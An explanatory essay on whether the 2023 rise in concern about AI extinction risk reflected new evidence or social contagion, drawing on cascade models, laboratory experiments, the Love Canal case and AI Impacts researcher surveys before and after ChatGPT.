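# The 2023 rise in concern about AI risk: telling new evidence from social contagion

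## What rose in 2023, and what has to be explained

For years a small number of AI researchers, philosophers and writers argued that machines more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. In 2023 the argument spread well beyond them. Heads of AI companies publicly endorsed it, newspapers put it on their front pages, and governments held a summit about it. People still disagree about what drove the change. One explanation is that the public and much of the research world were catching up with evidence of what AI could do. Another is that they became worried mostly because other people were.

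### The events

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose, as a free research preview (OpenAI, 2022). It gained a million users within days, according to Pedersen's *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2024). A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. Guzman's *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023) reported that it had top-level scores on standardised tests, including the bar exam, but still had some key limitations. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called for a halt of at least six months to the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

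On 1 May, news outlets reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems, had left Google (SiliconANGLE, *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks*, 2023). "I have suddenly switched my views", he said of machine intelligence in an interview quoted that week (Hamilton, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, 2023). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and whose signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wrote that extinction risk from AI "went mainstream" that year, though they doubted that it deserved the priority (*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, 2023). On 1 and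 2 November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a declaration that acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

### Four things that "concern" can mean

Attention, or *salience*, is the easiest to measure. It is how much notice a subject gets, whatever people think about how likely or serious it is. A sudden jump in attention is a *salience shock*. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 news articles that mention AI from the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. Coverage rose tenfold after the launch, from a level that was already historically high, and the articles tied AI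 more closely to danger. The tenfold figure is for all coverage of AI, so it doesn't show how much coverage of catastrophe rose. Pedersen sorted the themes in 55 newspaper and magazine articles that dealt with ChatGPT and touched on education. The theme of vulnerability, fear and existential risk appeared in 17 of the 44 articles from Canada's *Globe and Mail* but in only 2 of the 11 from *The Economist*, and it covers both extinction and much milder worries.

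Attention can also fall and return without much change in the argument. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) described a public that had moved on to using AI for work and birthday parties. Six months later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew over 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with the "nearly identical" post Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and attributed much of the difference to a public backlash against data centres. AI models had also improved a good deal in between, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of publicity. Still, a sixteenfold difference in audience for much the same message suggests that attention depends only loosely on content.

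Private belief is a separate matter. It is the probability that a person gives to *extinction-level risk*, meaning that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Someone can think this risk is high and seldom think about it. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls encountering this distinction while setting up the campaign group PauseAI US. A pause had polled well after the open letter, but AI safety experts in Berkeley replied that the issue was not salient to the public.

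People also differ in what they will say aloud. *Preference falsification* means publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because honesty would have bad social consequences. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the May statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Hendrycks had an interest in describing it that way, since it makes the worried camp look larger than it had seemed. But there are older reasons to expect hidden worry.

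In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned calm. Yudkowsky used this result in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, to argue that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. He argued that people who sit through smoke will get up for an alarm, even though the alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Grace (2021) replied that alarms do not reliably have this effect. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put while an alarm was ringing. In Grace's view, concern more often builds through accumulating evidence, discussion and a few people who accept the embarrassment of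 speaking early.

On either account, an open letter could prompt people who had privately worried about AI for years to speak up. *The Overton Window widens*, a 2023 forum post, was written for such people and listed mainstream outlets and famous people that had already raised the subject. But once the heads of the leading companies have signed a letter, a colleague who doubts its claims may prefer to keep quiet.

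Finally, activity rose, including research projects, grants, laws and summits. A *scientific fashion* is a shift of researchers towards a topic more because of its popularity, funding or prestige than because of its results. Governments can also act on a risk they think is improbable. An official who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand could readily have accepted the wording of the Bletchley Declaration.

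An invented example shows how much these four can diverge. At an institute with twenty researchers, fifteen privately put extinction-level risk at 2 per cent and five put it at 14 per cent, so the average is 5 per cent. The subject comes up at lunch once a month. None of them would admit in public to being worried, and one works on a safety project. Each row of the table after the first starts from that position and adds one event.

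| Event | Lunches on the subject, per month | Average private probability | Willing to voice worry in public | Working on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| A new chatbot fills the news | 20 | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Each reads a troubling technical result alone | 1 | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| A famous colleague signs a letter, and the five at 14% follow | 1 | 5% | 5 | 1 |
| A funder offers grants for safety work | 1 | 5% | 0 | 5 |

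A journalist who counts signatures would report a surge in alarm after the letter, even though nobody's opinion had changed, and would miss the one event that did change opinions.

### Signals, likelihood ratios and timelines

A *private signal* is evidence that one person has and others cannot see directly. According to OpenAI, the model behind ChatGPT came from a series that finished training in early 2022, so for much of that year staff who had tried it knew something about the state of the technology that most outsiders did not. ChatGPT's release in November let anyone with a browser try it.

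A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that AI will match skilled professionals at most office work within twenty years, and the observation is that a model does very well on the bar exam in 2023. If that result had a 60 per cent chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false, the ratio is 3. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 on the claim, a probability of 20 per cent, should multiply the odds by 3 to get 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. A frightening article that editors would have run whether or not there was any danger has a ratio of about 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate.

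A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Part of what changed in 2023 was that some timelines got shorter. Hinton, for example, had thought general AI was decades away and cut his estimate, as Lichtenberg recounts. A shorter timeline does not necessarily mean a higher estimate of the risk, because someone who comes to expect human-level AI in ten years instead of forty may still think it will be safe. Having less time to prepare is, however, one reason to think it less safe.

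### Updating, contagion, and publicity that carries evidence

If people were updating on overdue evidence in 2023, their low concern before then needs explaining more than the rise does. The arguments were already in print, and the notes to the pause letter cite several earlier books and papers on the subject. But many readers had lacked a sign that machines with general abilities were close, and the letter cited two papers on GPT-4 as such a sign. A chatbot that could converse and write code, followed within four months by a model that did well on professional exams, was more likely if progress was fast than if it was slow. People who had set the danger aside because such machines seemed remote therefore had a reason to reconsider. Because the same evidence reached them at the same time, they could all have reconsidered within the same few months without copying one another.

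People who see contagion start by arguing that no evidence connects a clever chatbot to the end of humanity. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that there was no more evidence for existential risk from AI in 2023 than in 1950, and that "ghost stories are contagious". Techdirt's *2023*, a critical history of that year's panic, traces the fear through a series of media events. Early stories dealt with copyright and cheating at school, Microsoft and Google then launched rival chatbots in February, and the mood turned when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published an account of a disturbing conversation with a chatbot. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* argues that scientists are as prone to groupthink as anyone else, so on this view expertise doesn't protect against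 it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the mechanism an *availability cascade*, in which repeated public mention makes a risk seem more plausible and so leads to more mention.

The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Whittaker's claim is about evidence of catastrophe, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 provided evidence of ability, such as higher test scores. Greater ability is a reason to be more afraid of catastrophe only for someone who already accepts that very able machines would be hard to control.

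The two readings can also mix, because publicity may have carried real evidence to people who had lacked it. A schoolteacher might hear about ChatGPT on the radio, try it that evening and be shaken by how well it writes. The broadcast prompted the teacher to try ChatGPT, but seeing what it could do changed the teacher's mind. A neighbour who hears the same programme and never tries the chatbot has only the presenter's tone to go on. A pollster who called that week would record both as newly worried, so a rise in concern that coincides with a burst of publicity does not by itself show contagion.

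### Why the cause matters

How a belief became common affects how much an onlooker should learn from the fact that so many people hold it, but doesn't settle whether it is true. As Lichtenberg points out, an availability cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

Before 2023, an outsider could discount the warnings because they came largely from a small community whose members had read the same books and had often chosen their work because of this worry. Mainstream machine-learning researchers were mostly outside that community and had professional reasons to think well of their own technology. If they came to share the worry, their concern is some outside confirmation of it if they looked into the question separately, but very little if they took the worry from one another or from the headlines.

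*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt some course of action, which is as likely to be right as wrong. Each person has one private signal and can see what earlier people chose, but not their signals. In this example, each signal is correct 70 per cent of the time. Ann goes first and follows her signal. Bob sees Ann adopt. If his own signal is favourable, he adopts too; if it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both have adopted when Carol's turn comes. Ann's signal must have been favourable and Bob's probably was, which together outweigh Carol's own signal, so she should adopt even if hers is unfavourable. The next person therefore learns nothing from her choice, and everyone after her is in the same position. This is an *information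 cascade*, a run of decisions in which each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies those before them.

With signals of that quality, if Ann and Bob both adopt, the odds that adopting is right are about 3 to 1, and they stay there even after the thousandth person adopts. The crowd ends up right about three times in four, hardly better than Ann alone. Ten people who each reported a favourable signal without seeing anyone else's choice would give odds of nearly 4,800 to 1. Researchers in 2023 had more to go on than Carol, because they could publish their reasons and try the models themselves. But they could also see who had signed, so their judgments were not independent like those of the ten people.

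## State what evidence, copying and publicity would each predict

In 2023, observers could see who signed a letter or gave a worried interview, but they had to guess why. The rival explanations make different predictions about other facts, such as whether people who never saw the letters also became more worried, or whether those who spoke up had been worried for years. Economists and legal scholars have worked out several of these explanations in enough detail to show how their predictions differ, and in some cases to quantify the differences.

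### Evidence that everyone can see

In the simplest account of how evidence changes minds, people respond to a new public result independently, each multiplying their prior odds by its likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 3, someone who began at 1 per cent ends at about 3 per cent, someone at 10 per cent ends at 25, and someone at 50 per cent ends at 75. They still disagree, but all have moved in the same direction. Someone who has never met a worried person moves as far as someone who works with dozens of them, provided both started from the same estimate. If later results point the other way, everyone should move back.

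People can also disagree about the ratio itself. A lawyer who thinks the bar exam mainly tests memory will treat a machine's high score as weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job. The same evidence can therefore change opinion in one profession but not in another, without any copying.

Agreement of this kind adds less evidence than it seems to, because ten people who have read the same test result have one piece of evidence between them. An outsider who learns that all ten have updated should multiply the odds by 3 once, not ten times (a factor of 59,049). If the result was misleading, perhaps because the exam questions were in the model's training data, all ten are wrong.

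### How a cascade forms, and how often it is wrong

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the model behind the example of Ann, Bob and Carol. The model's rules are enough to calculate how often such a crowd reaches the wrong conclusion.

If signals are correct 70 per cent of the time, as before, and adopting is in fact right, Ann gets a favourable signal and adopts with a probability of 70 per cent. Bob then adopts if his own signal is favourable (70 per cent), or if it is unfavourable and the coin comes up for adopting (half of 30 per cent), which makes 85 per cent. Both therefore adopt with a probability of 0.70 × 0.85, or 59.5 per cent. If Ann's signal is unfavourable (30 per cent), she rejects. Bob then rejects if his own signal is unfavourable (30 per cent), or if it is favourable and the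 coin comes up for rejecting (half of 70 per cent), which makes 65 per cent. Both therefore reject with a probability of 0.30 × 0.65, or 19.5 per cent. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases they choose differently. If adopting is in fact wrong, both adopt with a probability of 19.5 per cent and both reject with a probability of 59.5 per cent.

| First two choices | Chance if adopting is right | Chance if adopting is wrong | What Carol, who is third, should do |
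|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 59.5% | 19.5% | Adopt, whatever her signal |
| Both reject | 19.5% | 59.5% | Reject, whatever her signal |
| One of each | 21% | 21% | Follow her signal |

Ann and Bob are about three times as likely to both adopt if adopting is right (59.5 against 19.5 per cent), so when Carol sees them both adopt, the odds that adopting is right are 3.05 to 1. If her own signal is unfavourable, she multiplies those odds by 30/70, which gives 1.31 to 1, or a 57 per cent chance that adopting is right. She therefore adopts against her own evidence, by a narrow margin. If Ann and Bob chose differently, their signals must have been opposite, so Carol ignores both choices and follows her own signal, as Ann did.

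A cascade nearly always starts early, because only a split between the first two people postpones it. The chance that no cascade has started is 21 per cent after two people, 4 per cent after four and 0.04 per cent after ten. Once a cascade starts, the chance that it favours the wrong choice is 19.5 out of 79, or about 25 per cent. In general, if *p* is the accuracy of each signal, the crowd settles on the right choice with probability *p*(1 + *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

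A secret ballot would be far more accurate than a cascade. A person deciding alone is right 70 per cent of the time, and watching a thousand predecessors adds about 5 percentage points. If eleven people with the same kind of signal each vote on their own evidence, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time, a gain of 22 points. Measured by odds, the whole cascading crowd provides about as much evidence as 1.3 independent signals.

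The order in which people decide also matters. If the first two signals are favourable and the next two unfavourable, everybody adopts, but if the same four signals come in the opposite order, everybody rejects. Weaker private evidence makes wrong cascades more common. Their share rises from 6 per cent when signals are right 90 per cent of the time to 43 per cent when signals are right 55 per cent of the time. Private evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction is surely nearer the weak end.

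A slightly better-informed leader can make a crowd less accurate. In a 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which the first person, Ann, has a signal that is right 71 per cent of the time, while everyone else's is right 70 per cent of the time. When Bob's signal conflicts with Ann's, he copies her instead of tossing a coin, because hers is more accurate. Everyone after him does the same, and the crowd is right only 71 per cent of the time instead of 75. They note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from deferring to the senior ones. Publicity about AI risk in 2023 tended to put senior people's views first. Bengio signed the pause letter within a week of its date, and anyone who signed later could see his name.

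In the same year, Abhijit Banerjee published a variant, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), in which people choose from a continuous range rather than between two options. The choice is like picking a door on a very long street, with a prize behind only one. Some people have no information. Others have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, and they can't tell which. Standing near the right door earns nothing, so a newcomer who sees someone at a door does best to stand at that same door, and a crowd can gather at the wrong one. This result depends on a near miss being worthless, so it would not carry over to estimates of AI risk, where saying 9 per cent when the best answer is 10 is hardly a mistake.

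Both models also assume that nobody holds nearly conclusive evidence. A person who did would act on it even if everyone else chose differently, and others would learn from that choice. According to the 2021 survey, if such evidence is possible, however rare, people eventually make the right choice, although it can take a very long time.

### Why cascades break easily

The odds that adopting is right stop growing at Carol, so weak public evidence can change people's choices even after a thousand have adopted. Suppose a public report then comes out against adopting, and such reports are right only 60 per cent of the time, less often than one person's private signal. The report cuts the odds from about 3 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Someone with an unfavourable signal then puts the chance that adopting is right at 47 per cent and rejects, while someone with a favourable signal still adopts. Because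 people are acting on their own evidence again, those who come later can learn from what they do.

Repeated news also tends to lead the crowd to the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 that if each person's own signal is right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth person has an 81 per cent chance of being in a correct cascade when there is no public news. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises that to 86 per cent, and ten raise it to 98 per cent. The researchers cite a possible real case, a New Mexico village where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety. None of the 84 growers planted it in 1945, 60 per cent did in 1947, and 3 per cent did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The growers could taste the corn for themselves, so the reversal would make sense even if nobody had copied a neighbour.

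Even a rumour of change can make a crowd switch sides. In the 2021 survey's example, after a hundred people have decided, there is a 10 per cent chance that the question is reopened, and so a 5 per cent chance that the right answer changes. The next person relies again on their own signal, and the crowd switches sides more than 9 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes.

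If copying alone had convinced people in 2023 that AI was becoming much more capable, the belief should have been easy to overturn, because new models gave everyone fresh information several times a year. Public evidence on whether very capable machines would escape human control is scarcer and harder to interpret, so a mistaken belief spread by copying could last much longer on that question.

According to the 1992 paper, conformity that depends on punishment grows sturdier as more people conform, while the thousandth person to join a cascade adds nothing to its strength. If people stopped voicing doubts about AI risk because they feared their colleagues' disapproval, a test result that weakened the case for concern wouldn't necessarily lead them to speak up again.

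### Why percentages are harder to copy than signatures

Signing an open letter reveals little of what the signer thinks. In the cascade that Carol started, people with favourable signals put the chance that adopting is right at 88 per cent and people with unfavourable signals put it at 57 per cent, yet all of them adopt. If they announced those percentages instead, others could work out who had which signal, and evidence would start to accumulate again. Open letters are therefore prone to cascades, and a private survey that asks for probabilities is a better way to find out what people think.

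Somewhat finer answers don't always help, though. In the 2021 survey's worked example, people choose from evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and their penalty is the square of the distance from the truth. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that the answer is 1 expects a penalty of 0.30 for choosing 1. If 0.5 is also an option, choosing it guarantees a penalty of only 0.25, so everyone chooses it and nobody learns anything. With five options instead of three, the crowd's typical error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. A questionnaire whose only answers are "yes", "no" and "unsure" could have the same problem.

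### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). A die roll picked one of two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with one light and two dark. Six students took turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, putting it back and guessing the urn. Everyone learned each guess but not the colour of the ball, and a correct guess earned $2. If the first two students guessed the same urn, each based on the ball they drew, a third student who drew the other colour should still have guessed that urn, because two draws against one favour it by 2 to 1. Cascades formed in a little over 70 per cent of the rounds in which the draws made one possible.

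Agreement alone doesn't prove that a cascade has formed, since people may each have reached the same answer from their own evidence. Someone in a true cascade would make the same choice whatever their own signal, and observing the choice alone can't reveal that. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) therefore asked participants for their beliefs as well as observing their choices.

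Later work shows that people are less ready to defer than the theory requires. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) analysed 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, mostly from the same experiments, in a comment with the same title as Weizsäcker's paper, *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* Weizsäcker had used the data to estimate how often each urn came up and how accurate the signals were, although participants knew the true figures. With the true figures, the bias was smaller. Participants went against their own signal once the chance that it was wrong reached 61 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in Weizsäcker's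 analysis. When the evidence favoured following others, they did so 60 per cent of the time and earned 87 per cent of what the best choices would have paid.

When people trust their own signals slightly too much, those who choose after them are more likely to be right. If Bob follows his own signal instead of tossing a coin, two matching choices reveal two signals, and the share of wrong cascades in the 70 per cent example falls from 25 to about 16 per cent.

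People also make the opposite mistake of counting other people's evidence more than once. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, gave each participant a private whole number, showed them what earlier participants had entered, and asked them to enter the sum of their own number and all the earlier private numbers. When people moved one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the last entry, and 75 per cent did. Participants earned 76 per cent of the maximum, a little more than the 71 per cent they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

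The results were much worse when four people moved at once. Suppose the first four hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, which total 10. Each of the next four sees those entries and adds 10 to their own number, so the 10 is now in four entries. Anyone in the third group who adds up the second group's entries has counted the 10 four times and should subtract it three times. Participants subtracted something in about 35 per cent of cases at that stage, and in about 10 per cent later. Most games ended with entries ten times too extreme, and on average people would have earned more by ignoring one another.

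Other evidence suggests that double-counting is not universal. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues had people take turns stating graded beliefs about the value of a good. The results fit overconfidence in one's own signal rather than double-counting. Eyster and colleagues had also found little harm when people took turns. The danger seems greatest when many people speak at once after hearing the same earlier speakers, and the 2023 debate often looked like that. If ten columnists read the same interview with Hinton and each write a worried article that weekend, a reader who treats the articles as ten independent opinions counts Hinton's opinion ten times.

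These are small, artificial tasks with a correct answer and prompt payment. They show that people copy one another, but imperfectly, and that their mistakes depend on what each person can see. They can't show how much AI researchers copied one another.

### Publicity and approval

In the models so far, everyone wants the right answer and reasons well. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) adds that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind (the *availability heuristic*), and that they care what others think of them. In a *reputational cascade*, people speak and act as if they share what looks like the dominant belief, to win approval or avoid disapproval. Each person who does this makes the belief look more dominant, so the next person can expect more disapproval for disagreeing.

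Kuran and Sunstein describe how these processes combine in an *availability cascade*, usually after a striking event. Coverage makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely. People with little information take their neighbours' alarm as evidence, while people with doubts keep them to themselves. Alarm grows, which gives reporters more to cover. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start or feed this process *availability entrepreneurs*, and note that their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both.

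Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with earth and sold it to the local school board for $1. More than 200 houses and a school were built on and around the site. The canal overflowed after heavy rains in 1976, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. In 1978 tests found low levels of carcinogens in some basements, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency judged that they posed no threat.

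Lois Gibbs, a resident who had read the newspaper stories, went door to door and became the homeowners' leader. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Officials who questioned the danger risked fierce criticism, and some people accused doubters of helping a cover-up. In early 1980 a study found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before other scientists had reviewed it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. That May, residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered another 700 families relocated. Within the year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites across the country.

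According to Kuran and Sunstein, other scientists later discredited the chromosome study, and follow-up research found no abnormal health trends among residents. They also cite a 1982 federal study that took 6,000 samples of soil, air and water from the evacuated area and elsewhere and found no evidence of contamination. Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems in 1987. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the clean-up programme.

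The case is less clear than this account suggests. The waste was real, the canal had overflowed, and the later studies had not been done in 1978. Moving pregnant women and small children away while tests continued was a reasonable precaution, even if the danger proved small. The 1982 finding was also open to dispute. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Habitability of the Love Canal Area* (1983) that the available data could not show whether the area was safe or unsafe. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting a law on waste sites before the newspapers took up the story, so publicity did not create all of the official concern.

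Kuran and Sunstein also grant that publicity campaigns often do good by forcing attention to neglected problems, and their examples of availability cascades include the struggle for black civil rights in the United States. They count Love Canal as a costly error because of what scientists found afterwards. The petitions, the television programmes and the pressure on doubters would have looked much the same if the chemicals had been making people ill.

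The parallel with AI is therefore mainly a guide to what else to look for. If publicity drove the rise in concern, people who saw more coverage should have become more worried than those who saw less, even when the coverage contained no new evidence. Vivid incidents should also have worried people more than dry but equally informative ones. For instance, a columnist's account of a disturbing conversation with a chatbot should have alarmed more people than a careful measurement of what the same chatbot could do.

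### Opinions that people already held

Concern for reputation can also keep a widespread worry hidden. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) tries to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Its explanation relies on the difference between the preferences people hold privately and those they express publicly. Many people disliked their governments but hid it, which made those governments look invincible, even to others who were hiding the same dislike. Opposition could then grow explosively once enough people lost their fear.

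In this mechanism, each person speaks only after enough others have. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* uses the term *threshold sequence* for a list of people ordered by how many dissidents each would need to see before joining them. Suppose ten engineers at an AI company each privately put extinction-level risk at 10 per cent, but none will be the first to say so. Amir and Beth would each speak if one colleague already had, Chen would need two, Dana three, and so on up to Jo, who would need all nine others.

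At first nobody speaks, and each engineer may suppose that the others are calm. Then Amir decides to retire and, with nothing left to lose, gives an interview. Beth speaks because one colleague has, Chen because two have, and so on until Jo becomes the tenth. The number of engineers publicly expressing concern has gone from none to all ten, perhaps within a week, but an anonymous poll would have shown an average of 10 per cent both before and after.

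A small change in one person would have stopped the cascade. If Chen had needed three colleagues to speak first instead of two, only Amir and Beth would have spoken. An outsider comparing the two offices would see ten worried engineers in one and two in the other, although private opinion was identical in both. Slee (2012) makes the same point in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* by comparing a spark that dies out with an identical one that starts a prairie fire.

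Such a release is hard to predict because nobody can see people's thresholds in advance. It is also easy to claim afterwards, since it may suit people to say they always agreed once a movement has succeeded. The claim therefore needs evidence of what people thought before the event, such as anonymous surveys, private letters or the recollections of colleagues who had no reason to flatter them. Hendrycks's description of the May 2023 statement as a "coming-out" would be more convincing if records from 2021 or 2022 showed the same signatories worrying in private.

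Release can also change private opinion. In Slee's account of 1989, early protesters gave others information about how many people shared their discontent, and about the state itself. Similarly, an engineer who learns that nine respected colleagues have been worried for years gains some evidence about AI, provided that they reached their views separately. Living Economics argues that people who never hear a disfavoured thought may eventually stop thinking it, so a secret poll taken before the release might understate how persuasive the argument would be once people heard it.

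### Telling the explanations apart

No single observation can distinguish these accounts. Timing helps little because GPT-4 came out only eight days before the date on the pause letter, which makes it hard to separate responses to the model from responses to the letter using statistical tests for contagion. People's stated reasons help more, but few people admit to having followed a crowd, and those who have often adopt its arguments along with its conclusion. Actions can also mislead, since a researcher may change topic to get a grant without changing any belief about the danger, as models of fashion in science allow.

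Measuring private beliefs before and after is the most useful way to tell the explanations apart. If public statements changed but private beliefs did not, the likely explanations are release and reputational pressure. People who were already worried had been holding back (release), while people who were not worried before or after were probably going along with others (reputational pressure). If private concern did rise, the next step is to find out whether it rose among people who had seen the evidence but little of the publicity. The table gives the pattern expected from each process alone, though several probably ran at once in 2023.

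| Explanation | Private beliefs | Timing | Stated reasons | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common evidence | Change in people who see the evidence and think it relevant, even if they know nobody who is worried | Soon after the evidence appears; people with early access move first | Particular results, which would persuade just as well coming from a stranger | Lasts when coverage fades; reverses if contrary evidence arrives |
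| Information cascade | Move part of the way towards the crowd and then stop; people who act alike still differ in how sure they are | After visible choices by early or respected people | Who else has signed or changed their mind | Fragile: modest public news can reverse it |
| Availability cascade | Rise with exposure to coverage, whether or not it contains new evidence; some people only pretend to agree | After vivid events and campaigns | Memorable stories, and a sense that everyone is worried | Fades with coverage, unless new laws, organisations or social pressure keep it going |
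| Released private opinion | Change little; anonymous answers from before the rise already show the worry | Sudden, once someone shows that it is safe to speak | Long-held arguments, with earlier private notes or conversations to back them up | Statements continue while speaking stays safe; the belief outlasts them |

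## Compare AI researchers' answers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, with nearly the same questions each time. Katja Grace, who wrote the reply to Yudkowsky about fire alarms, led all three. The second survey closed almost four months before ChatGPT came out, and the third closed after both open letters, about a week before the Bletchley summit. AI Impacts publishes the answers without names, so respondents had little reason to hide worry or to feign it. If private fear spread widely among researchers in 2023, the third survey should show more worry than the second.

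### Who took part, and what they had to answer

AI Impacts surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2016 and 2022. In 2022 it invited a random half of the people who had published there the year before, and 738 took part, a response rate of 17 per cent. For 2023 it added four venues, invited about 20,000 authors and offered them $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

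The main question about timelines is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents estimated when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation.

AI Impacts asked about risk in two ways. It asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also answered one of three versions of a direct question about extinction-level risk. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In the second, they estimated the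 probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause this. The third, new in 2023, was the general version with a limit of 100 years.

### What moved and what stayed put

The table's figures come from the journal article, except the means for the direct questions, which come from the preprint of the same title by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). A dash means neither source gives a figure for 2016.

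| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of machines doing every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extinction-level risk, general version, mean | – | 15.7% | 16.2% |
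| Extinction-level risk, loss-of-control version, mean | – | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Share wanting society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

AI researchers' predicted date for machines doing every task better than humans moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six. Predicted dates for individual tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay, changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier dates and 11 had later ones, and on average the dates moved one year earlier.

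Estimates of risk did not go up. In both years, the median was 5 per cent for the general version of the direct question and 10 per cent for the loss-of-control version. Support for more safety research rose by 2 points, well within sampling error, and a third of respondents in both years wanted "much more" of it, according to AI Impacts.

Researchers' attitudes had already changed before ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, support for more safety research grew by 19 points, and the median probability researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20 to 10 per cent. The publicity of 2023 came too late to have caused this shift, but the surveys can't show whether new results or persuasive colleagues did.

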